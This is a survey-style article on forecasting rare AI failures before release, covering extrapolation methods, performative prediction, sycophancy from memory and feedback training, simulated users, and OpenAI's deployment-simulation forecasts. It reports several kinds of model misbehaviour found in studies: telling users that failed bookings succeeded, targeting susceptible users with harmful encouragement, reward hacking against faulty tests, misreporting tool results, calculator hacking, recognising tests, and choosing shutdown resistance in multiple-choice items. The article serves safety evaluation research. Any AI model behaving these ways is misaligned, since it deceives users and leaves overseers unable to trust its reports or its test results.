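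4. The developer extends the line to rarer queries. To predict the worst of 100,000 queries, the developer reads off the score that only one query in 100,000 should reach and converts it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues had reasons to expect this pattern, but no proof that elicitation probabilities must follow it.

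Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1% score at least −2.0 and the highest-scoring query scores −1.5. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. The highest score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst of 100,000 queries should score about −0.5, which is a 19% probability of failure. The test would probably have shown no failures if it had sampled only one response per query.

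Jones and colleagues first tried the method on requests for 19 kinds of dangerous information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each kind. The team used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual result. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

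The average error, however, corresponded to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method, so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate. Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole responses and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

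Another experiment is closer to how companies build tutors and other specialised products. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or resist shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, in cases where no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice the likelier one. Developers would most need a forecast in these cases, because they would have no warning from the test. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does in an open conversation.

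*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later proposed a more precise way to estimate the probabilities that the forecasts start from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that deployment simulation also loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough, and that methods which search for extreme failures can find them without showing how often they would occur.

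### When test and deployment queries differ

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of users, subjects and ways of asking. Their experiments met this condition because the team drew both sets of queries from one collection. A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), did much the same, randomly dividing 7,725 queries between test and deployment. These results show that the extrapolation can work when only the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people may start using it in new settings.

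Even a fixed population can cause trouble if it contains a small, unusual group. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) calls this a hidden mode. If a share s of queries comes from the unusual group, the chance that a test of m queries contains none of them while a deployment of N queries contains at least one is

(1 − s)^m × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a user in an unusual kind of crisis. If the test covers 1,000 conversations and the product then has a million, there is a 99% chance that the test includes no such conversation but later use includes at least one. In that case, the ten highest test scores would all come from ordinary users, and the line fitted through them would give no information about people in that kind of crisis.

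If there is no limit on how much the test and deployment distributions can differ, a clean test gives no information about the failure rate in use. Kaur proves this with a case in which all the failures occur on one kind of query, which hardly ever appears in the test but makes up nearly all of real use. A test of any size can then be clean while the product fails almost every time. This case is extreme, but the difference between tests and real use can be measured. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of text similarity, prompts within the test sets scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real queries. Tests of harmful requests are supposed to differ from everyday use, so they aren't bad tests of deliberate misuse, but their results don't carry over to ordinary conversations.

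A developer can reduce the gap by testing on recent conversations, but releasing an adaptive product can itself change the conversations that follow.

### When the product changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of this problem. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default.

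In ordinary machine learning theory, the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results when a developer deploys a model with settings θ. A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

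A launch review can't directly measure how an adaptive product will behave after launch, because it tests the new model on data that people produced while using the old model or no model. More of this data makes the measurement more precise, but it still won't show how the new model behaves once people are using it.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues studied a simplified version, in which the developer repeatedly finds the best model for the data produced by the last one. If this process reaches a model that is already the best one for the data it produces, further retraining changes nothing, and the model is called performatively stable. Retraining is certain to settle down in this way if

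ε < γ/β

ε (epsilon) measures how strongly people react, meaning how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one, and β (beta) measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that is one half, four rounds reduce the distance to a sixteenth or less. If people react so strongly that εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining can alternate between two models and never settle. For example, drivers might crowd onto whichever road the last traffic forecast showed as empty, so that each new forecast favors the other road.

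An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that pupils without a tutor need help with 30% of the steps in their exercises, and the developer sets the tutor to help with that share. Pupils get used to the help, so the share of steps they need help with becomes 30% plus half the share the tutor provides. After the first release, they need help with 45% of steps. The developer retrains the tutor to match, and the need rises to 52.5%, then about 56%, and eventually settles at 60%. If the loss is the squared difference between the help needed and the help given, β and γ are equal, so retraining settles whenever ε is below 1, and here ε is 0.5. If pupils reacted more than twice as strongly, with ε at 1.1, the need would rise with each retraining until the tutor did every step.

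At 60% the tutor gives as much help as its pupils need, so its loss is zero. But the pupils now need twice as much help as before they had a tutor. The launch review could have measured the original 30% perfectly, with millions of exercises, and still have missed this change. The developer could also mistake the stable result for success, because the loss measures how well the tutor meets pupils' demand for help, not what they can do alone.

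The theory explains why a test can go out of date, but developers can't yet use it to predict how quickly that will happen for a particular chatbot or tutor. The guarantee requires a loss with a single, clearly curved minimum, which large neural networks do not generally have. It also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, although pupils who have relied on a tutor for a year may behave differently from new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) assumes, more realistically, that the next round of data depends on both the model and the current data. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results in a simulation of credit scoring that used real financial records but invented rules for how applicants would react. For AI products, developers have to estimate how strongly users react from evidence about real people, or at least from experiments such as those that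 train models on simulated user feedback.

### Behaviour that nobody grades

All of these calculations require a definition of failure and a grader that can recognise it. Suppose the grader detects only a share c of real failures. If it finds none in n independent conversations, the rule of three limits the detected rate to 3/n, so the true rate could be as high as 3/(c × n). With 3,000 conversations and a grader that catches 60% of failures, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. More conversations can make up for a weak grader, but if nobody has thought to grade a behaviour, c is zero and no number of conversations gives an upper bound.

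The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, was sycophantic, and its tests did not grade that behaviour. Ten times as many prompts would have made the mathematics and coding scores more precise, but would not have measured sycophancy.

Medicine has the same problem with side effects. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine the results of medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. AI developers can partly check how thorough their own search is by testing a model known to have the fault they are looking for and counting how often their procedure detects it, though this works only for faults that someone has already named. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

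A developer that has kept its test transcripts can grade them again when someone thinks of a new fault to look for. Regrading would have caught sycophancy where the flattery was visible in the replies. It would not show whether cognitive offloading had left a pupil unable to work alone, because that harm appears after the transcript ends.

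## Laboratory studies of long conversations, memory and user feedback

Researchers can reproduce several of the changes a product undergoes after launch without releasing it. They write a long conversation, add stored information about a user, or train a model on the approval of simulated users, then compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. These experiments are good for identifying what causes a behaviour, because researchers can alter one thing at a time. But the researchers choose the users and the questions, so the rates they measure may differ greatly from those in real use.

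### Tutors under pressure from a pupil

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models teach when a pupil steers them towards bad teaching. In one example, a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks, "Is x = 2?" A good tutor would have the pupil put 2 into the equation and see what comes out. A bad tutor would reply that x = 5 and write out every step, which is correct and clear but leaves the pupil nothing to work out.

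The SafeTutors benchmark sorts such failures into 11 harm dimensions, divided into 48 narrower risks. Some dimensions concern the pupil's thinking, such as cognitive harm (which includes cognitive offloading) and metacognitive harm (where pupils stop checking their own understanding). Others cover motivation, false information, cheating, and explanations pitched at the wrong level. The test set has 3,135 single-turn items and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns, in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Hazra and colleagues ran it on ten open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three other models graded each response by majority vote.

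In the best-known result, pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% in single-turn items to 77.8% in multi-turn ones. That figure covers only one of the 11 dimensions, pedagogical relationship, which includes trusting the tutor too readily, depending on it and becoming emotionally attached to it. Across all dimensions, the average harm rate rose by only about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. Informational harm, such as a misleading scientific explanation, fell from 60.5% to 11.9%, perhaps because the longer conversations gave the models more context.

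These figures all come from tests designed to provoke bad teaching, so none of them is a rate for ordinary pupils. To make a single-turn item, the team took a normal exercise and added a question, such as a request for a shortcut, that pushed the tutor towards a particular kind of bad teaching. For the multi-turn items, they used a red-teaming method called crescendo, in which the user starts with an innocent request and escalates step by step. They then used GPT-5.2 to remove items that did not push hard enough. The 77.8% therefore applies to tutors facing a pupil who keeps pushing for five to eight turns. Some real pupils do this, but the benchmark doesn't measure how many.

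The comparison also can't show that long conversations cause the failures, because the multi-turn items contain more pressure as well as more messages. To separate the two, researchers would need equally long conversations with a pupil who was trying to learn. The pupil's messages also came from a stored data set, so a good hint in the second turn couldn't change what the pupil asked in the third.

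SafeTutors is more useful for showing what single-question tests can miss. On the pedagogical relationship dimension, GPT-5-mini's harm rates ranged across subjects from 9% to 22% on single-turn items and from 88% to 93% on multi-turn ones. Larger models were not reliably safer. On single-turn items, the largest Qwen2.5 model had a lower harm rate than the smallest in 17 of 33 combinations of subject and dimension, and a higher one in 14. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about tutors built on current models.

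### Memory and user profiles

Memory allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without information about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) did this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging 90 queries each. A model then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

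The researchers asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where other users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context, and the change in percentage points when the model also received a student's conversations or memory profile.

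| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this was partly because they supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply. If they are right, a developer could make a product much more sycophantic by rewriting a prompt, without storing anything new about its users. The researchers could not test the companies' own memory features directly, so they built a simple version, and the real features may work differently.

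Jain and colleagues also looked for a subtler kind of sycophancy, in which a model frames an explanation to suit the user's politics. The students rated how closely explanations of ten US policy topics matched their own views. Giving a model a student's conversations did not significantly change these ratings on average for either of the two models tested. Ratings rose only when the model could accurately infer the student's politics, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

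Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with invented users in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages in which a user makes a doubtful or disputed claim, and counted only replies that failed to challenge a claim when they should have, so models were not penalised for agreeing with users who were right. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised this inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and the effect shrank when about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) separated the profile from the message.

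Memory can also change a model's answers to factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes cases like that of a user who mentions learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, then later asks whether it is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the wrong answer that the earlier conversation would suggest in 19% of such cases when it had no access to that conversation, and in 32% to 43% when it had the full conversation or one of seven memory systems. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 27% to between 44% and 65%. In three of the memory systems, about six in ten of all errors occurred after the system had found the relevant information, so better retrieval alone would not have prevented them.

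*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and reported the highest figure, a median failure rate of 97% for sycophancy caused by memory. Two features of the test raise that figure. The team used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted an item as failed if any one of three replies was bad. Under that rule, a model whose replies were bad half the time would fail 87.5% of items if the replies were independent. Pulipaka and colleagues believe these items come close to the risk in real use, but the search for failures makes that doubtful. The rate fell substantially when the team switched memory off, which is better evidence that memory was part of the cause.

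Removing the problem without losing the benefits of memory is harder. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only memories whose text closely resembled the question. The strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. The instruction helped when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but made the model worse at using valid preferences. Asking the model "Are you sure?" usually made its answers worse.

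These studies also offer some evidence about the effect of length alone. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long, unrelated conversation about mathematics, science and coding before the user's message, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.5 points. Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their items at the end of longer conversations and found failure rates close to those for single questions, although sycophancy was already so common that it had little room to rise. Jain and colleagues, however, found that unrelated conversations containing nothing about the user increased sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The effect of length therefore seems to vary by model, and none of these changes is close to the 60-point rise in SafeTutors. The studies measured different behaviours, but the gap suggests that the pupil's escalating pressure contributed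 more to that rise than the number of messages did.

### Training on users' approval

Unlike memory, training on user feedback changes the model's weights, so it can affect every later conversation. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used simulated users, and repeated four steps:

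1. The chatbot replied to thousands of simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the users, rated the conversations.
3. Training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely, and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.
4. The new version of the chatbot went back to the first step.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. They covered four kinds of conversation: therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. The model behaved well at first in nearly all of them, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy-like talks, it began to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted approval for them. In the travel bookings, the booking tool always failed. Users could not see this and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them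 that their booking had succeeded.

In these experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is implausible for therapy-like conversations, where many people would value honest advice, so the team also trained the chatbot with groups of users in which only a small share rewarded it. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

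The chatbot could do this because the text it received included a description of each user. Some descriptions implied that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and others that the user made independent decisions. Independent users gave good ratings to sound advice, while susceptible users gave them to encouragement. Giving everyone the same kind of reply would lose approval from one group, so training favoured a chatbot that used the description to choose its reply. The chatbot needed no explicit instruction to look for vulnerable people. The result also held when the descriptions did not directly call the susceptible users gullible.

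An average score can hide this pattern. Suppose, to simplify, that 2% of users are susceptible, and the chatbot gives harmful encouragement to all of them and to nobody else. The failure rate is then 2% across all users but 100% for susceptible users. A test set can also miss such a small group. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, chatbots trained on feedback often scored about the same as the original model, and the version trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference.

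The safeguards they tried gave mixed results:

- Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores could have thought that the problem was solved.
- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of this filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.
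- Using a model to look for harmful replies worked when the harm was obvious, as in the therapy-like talks, but was less reliable for subtle steering. The developer also had to check conversations like those used in training, because other prompts might not trigger the behaviour.

Harmful behaviour also emerged when the team trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama. The simulated users are the weaker part of the evidence. Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated feedback does not represent most people, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority, which is a fair defence of the claim that such targeting is possible. However, the simulated minority also gave consistent ratings and was easy to recognise from its descriptions. Real ratings are likely to be sparser and noisier, which could make the pattern harder for a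 model to learn.

Later studies that used feedback from real people found milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly on users' "Love" reactions to its messages. Many of the messages that received them were affectionate farewells, so the chatbot started saying goodbye more often. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reactions had a moderate weight in training, and to 2.8% when they had a heavy one. With the heavy weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Lowering the weight limited the problem but did not remove it.

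*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot already in public use, reports similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave them at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and this rewarded flattery. They also tended to rate final answers but not clarifying questions, so the reward model learned to favor long answers over useful questions. The team concluded that such signals were unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which also used thumbs ratings, had more serious effects than either study describes.

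Developers also train models on comparisons by paid annotators and on scores from other models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user deserved agreement. These results only weakly support the common view that human raters teach models to flatter.

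Their evidence on automated grading is a little stronger. They picked 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. Without being asked to, it wrote instructions for supportiveness that rewarded replies validating the user's views. The team then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with instructions that favoured a value and others with instructions that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. This small gap had grown throughout training and appeared for all 20 values. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. A developer can therefore increase sycophancy by accident while trying to make a model kinder, but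 this experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

### Feedback loops without retraining

A feedback loop can also form while a model's weights stay fixed. The model produces an answer, receives a reaction, and processes both before it tries again. If the reaction rewards something other than what the user needs, each new attempt can move further from that need. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, a term that *COBALT* (2026) traces to 2024 work by Pan and colleagues.

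The loop is easiest to see when one model revises its text to suit another model's comments, and the second model then scores the new version. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes research in which the scores kept rising while the true quality of the text fell. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, warns of the same problem when a single model does both jobs, because it may produce text that exploits weaknesses in its own scoring.

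*COBALT* shows that the problem persists in newer models. The researchers asked models to write programs and gave them feedback from tests, some of which were wrong. The models could change only their own code, not the tests. Even the most recent models often changed their code to satisfy the incorrect feedback.

An AI tutor could enter a similar loop with a pupil. If the pupil complains about a hint, the tutor might offer a bigger one. If the pupil sounds happier each time the tutor reveals more, the conversation provides more and more evidence that revealing more works, and the tutor may end up giving the full solution. In the theory of performative prediction, such a loop runs through retraining and can take months, but here it could happen in ten minutes. Starting a new conversation would break the loop unless the product had stored a note that the pupil prefers full solutions.

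### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Many of these experiments replace people with language models or written scripts, which is cheap and avoids exposing real people to harm. Williams and colleagues, for example, could hardly have justified training a chatbot on the reactions of real people with drug problems. But the results depend on how closely the substitutes resemble the people who will use the product.

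*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) directly compares simulated users with real ones. In the study, 451 people worked with an AI system on 165 tasks, and 31 language models then played the user on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. As a result, the AI system succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback, so a developer who used them as judges would overestimate how satisfied people would be.

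Simulated users can make the estimated failure rate too low or too high. A language model playing an ordinary user tends to make the test too easy, while the simulated pupils in SafeTutors were meant to make it hard. A developer can't assume that the true failure rate lies between the two estimates, because both kinds of simulation may leave out the same behaviour. A real pupil might misread a hint, give up without saying so, or copy the answer into an exercise book and close the program.

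*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) points out that how closely a simulation must match real people depends on its purpose. Simulated users can help find faults even if they are unrealistic, because a developer can check each fault afterwards. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which a simulated user testing an interface raised many usability problems that human testers had not. Simulations also suit comparisons in which every version of a product receives the same messages, such as the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues with and without a profile. They are much less suitable for estimating how common a problem is, because that depends on how many real people behave like the simulated users.

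Learning is particularly hard to simulate. A language model playing a weak pupil has to act as if it can't solve problems that it can. It also has to improve at a believable pace as it practises, which *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes as a challenge for current methods. That paper compares simulated pupils' messages with those in 2,000 real tutoring conversations, and warns that developers can't tell whether a tutor built with simulated pupils is reliable unless they have tested the simulated pupils. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a valid simulation needs an explicit account of what the pupil knows and how that knowledge changes.

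Such a model would make the assumptions easier to check, but its predictions about learning would still depend on them. If its designers assume that pupils learn less when a tutor gives them the answer, the simulated pupils will learn less. To find out how much less real pupils learn, researchers have to test them without the tutor.

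## Forecasts made before release and checked against real use

A developer with a popular product can build its tests from real users' past conversations instead of inventing users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's version of this method, called deployment simulation, to forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave, then measured how often they did. Marcus Williams also led the 2024 experiments in which chatbots learned to give harmful encouragement to susceptible simulated users.

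### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each message and everything before it, which together form the prefix, and discards the rest of the conversation.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes the next reply in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
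3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team has not yet listed.
4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each behaviour, and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model. The team checks whether its list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close each forecast came.

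In the paper, r(X → Y) is the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that people began with model Y. The team uses it to forecast r(X), the rate once people use X itself. For example, suppose a pupil asked an old AI tutor for the answer to a fractions problem, got a hint, and asked again. In the test, the old tutor's hint stays in the conversation and a new tutor answers the second request.

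The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. They covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouraging a user's emotional reliance on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

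Williams and colleagues forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, so GPT-5.4 was the stricter test. They registered forecasts for it on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day.

### Forecasting the direction of change

Launch reviewers need to know whether a fault will become more or less common. For comparison, the team used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses these prompts in launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 behaviours.

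In 13 cases, one of those nine behaviours became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one release to the next. Forecasts from deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases (92%), and forecasts from the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation forecasts got the direction right for 84% of changes at least that large.

The gap between 92% and 54% is based on only 13 cases. Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the prompts could not show any change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 cases involved GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the hard prompts got two. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with the simulation right in 8 and the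 hard prompts in 9.

### Forecasting the rate itself

Deployment simulation, unlike the hard prompts, directly gives a rate that the developer can check after release. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 behaviours in each of three releases, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

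That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always far more common than others, and a forecaster who remembers which faults are common will score well. GPT-5.4, for example, invented facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and unsafely assisted with self-harm in about 4. The published rates for GPT-5.4 correlate at about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and at about 0.87 with the rates for GPT-5.2, the previous release.

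Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this simple rival, which assumes that nothing changes. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If K of N real replies showed a behaviour and the forecast rate was p, the score was

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

with lower scores being better. Deployment simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, so the results did not support the hypothesis.

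The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
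| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on the first row, dishonesty about tools, which more than tripled at almost exactly the rate the simulation forecast. But the simulation also forecast a slight fall in encouragement of emotional reliance, which instead became two and a half times as common. The forecasts were too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of forbidden content, which is the more dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

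Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favoured the rival forecast of no change. The simulation came closer than that forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This helps to explain the overall result, but a developer cannot know before release which group a behaviour will fall into. A large forecast change is a more practical signal. For four behaviours, the simulation forecast a rate at least three times higher or lower than GPT-5.2's. Three of these rates moved in the forecast direction, but the rate of calculator hacking moved sharply the other way.

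The team also converted the hard prompts into rate forecasts, using the relationship between earlier models' scores and their real rates. Deployment simulation beat these forecasts for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). The team got that result after seeing the outcomes and correcting two mistakes, both of which had favoured its own method, so it does not treat the result as confirmation. The forecasts registered before release did not significantly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13).

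### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, in which a model presents sums as web searches, first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before launch. This is good evidence that replaying ordinary conversations can reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. But it is only one case, and an easy one, because calculator hacking was relatively common in GPT-5.1.

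For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur with a prevalence of 0.003% or more. The rule of three would give a threshold about seven times lower for the 700,000 real conversations examined after release, but the team did not count on the audit to notice a behaviour that appeared fewer than ten times. A behaviour at the 0.003% threshold should appear about 20 times in those conversations, and very probably at least ten. The audit found nothing new. Concluding that the prediction was right assumes that the audit always recognises a new behaviour that appears ten times, and calculator hacking is the only evidence so far that it can.

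The simulation did much worse at forecasting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At ten million replies a day, a developer would have expected 170 cases a day and seen 3,520.

To locate the cause, the team ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued prefixes from its own real conversations. This allowed two comparisons:

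- The difference between the new simulation, r(5.4 → 5.4), and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the simulated environment. Both use conversations from the same release, but the software and tools may differ from those of the live product.
- The difference between r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4) comes from the conversations. The model and the simulated environment are the same, but in one case the prefixes come from GPT-5.2's users and in the other from GPT-5.4's.

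The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect imitation of the live product, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was that it generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. The two sources of error can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that either part of the simulation was accurate.

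Changes in the conversations had a small effect, which is encouraging because the theory of performative prediction says that releasing a model changes the data it later receives. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same chatbot, and their conversations took place a few months apart. A school's first AI tutor, or a chatbot with a new memory feature, could change people's behaviour far more.

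Rates also drifted while a single release was in use. When Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the earlier GPT-5 models, the typical variation within a release was larger than the typical difference between adjacent releases. For the behaviours that varied most, the difference between releases was larger. Changes in use could have caused the drift, but so could OpenAI's changes to system prompts and other adjustments during these periods. A forecast that was accurate on launch day could therefore be wrong a few weeks later. The team had sampled prefixes from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

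### Whether a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, which can make even a test with many prompts misleading. The team compared GPT-5.2's real conversations, simulated ones, and six groups of traditional tests on three measures.

In the simplest check, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as tests, depending on the group, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations, so the model judged them to be real about as often as it did actual conversations.

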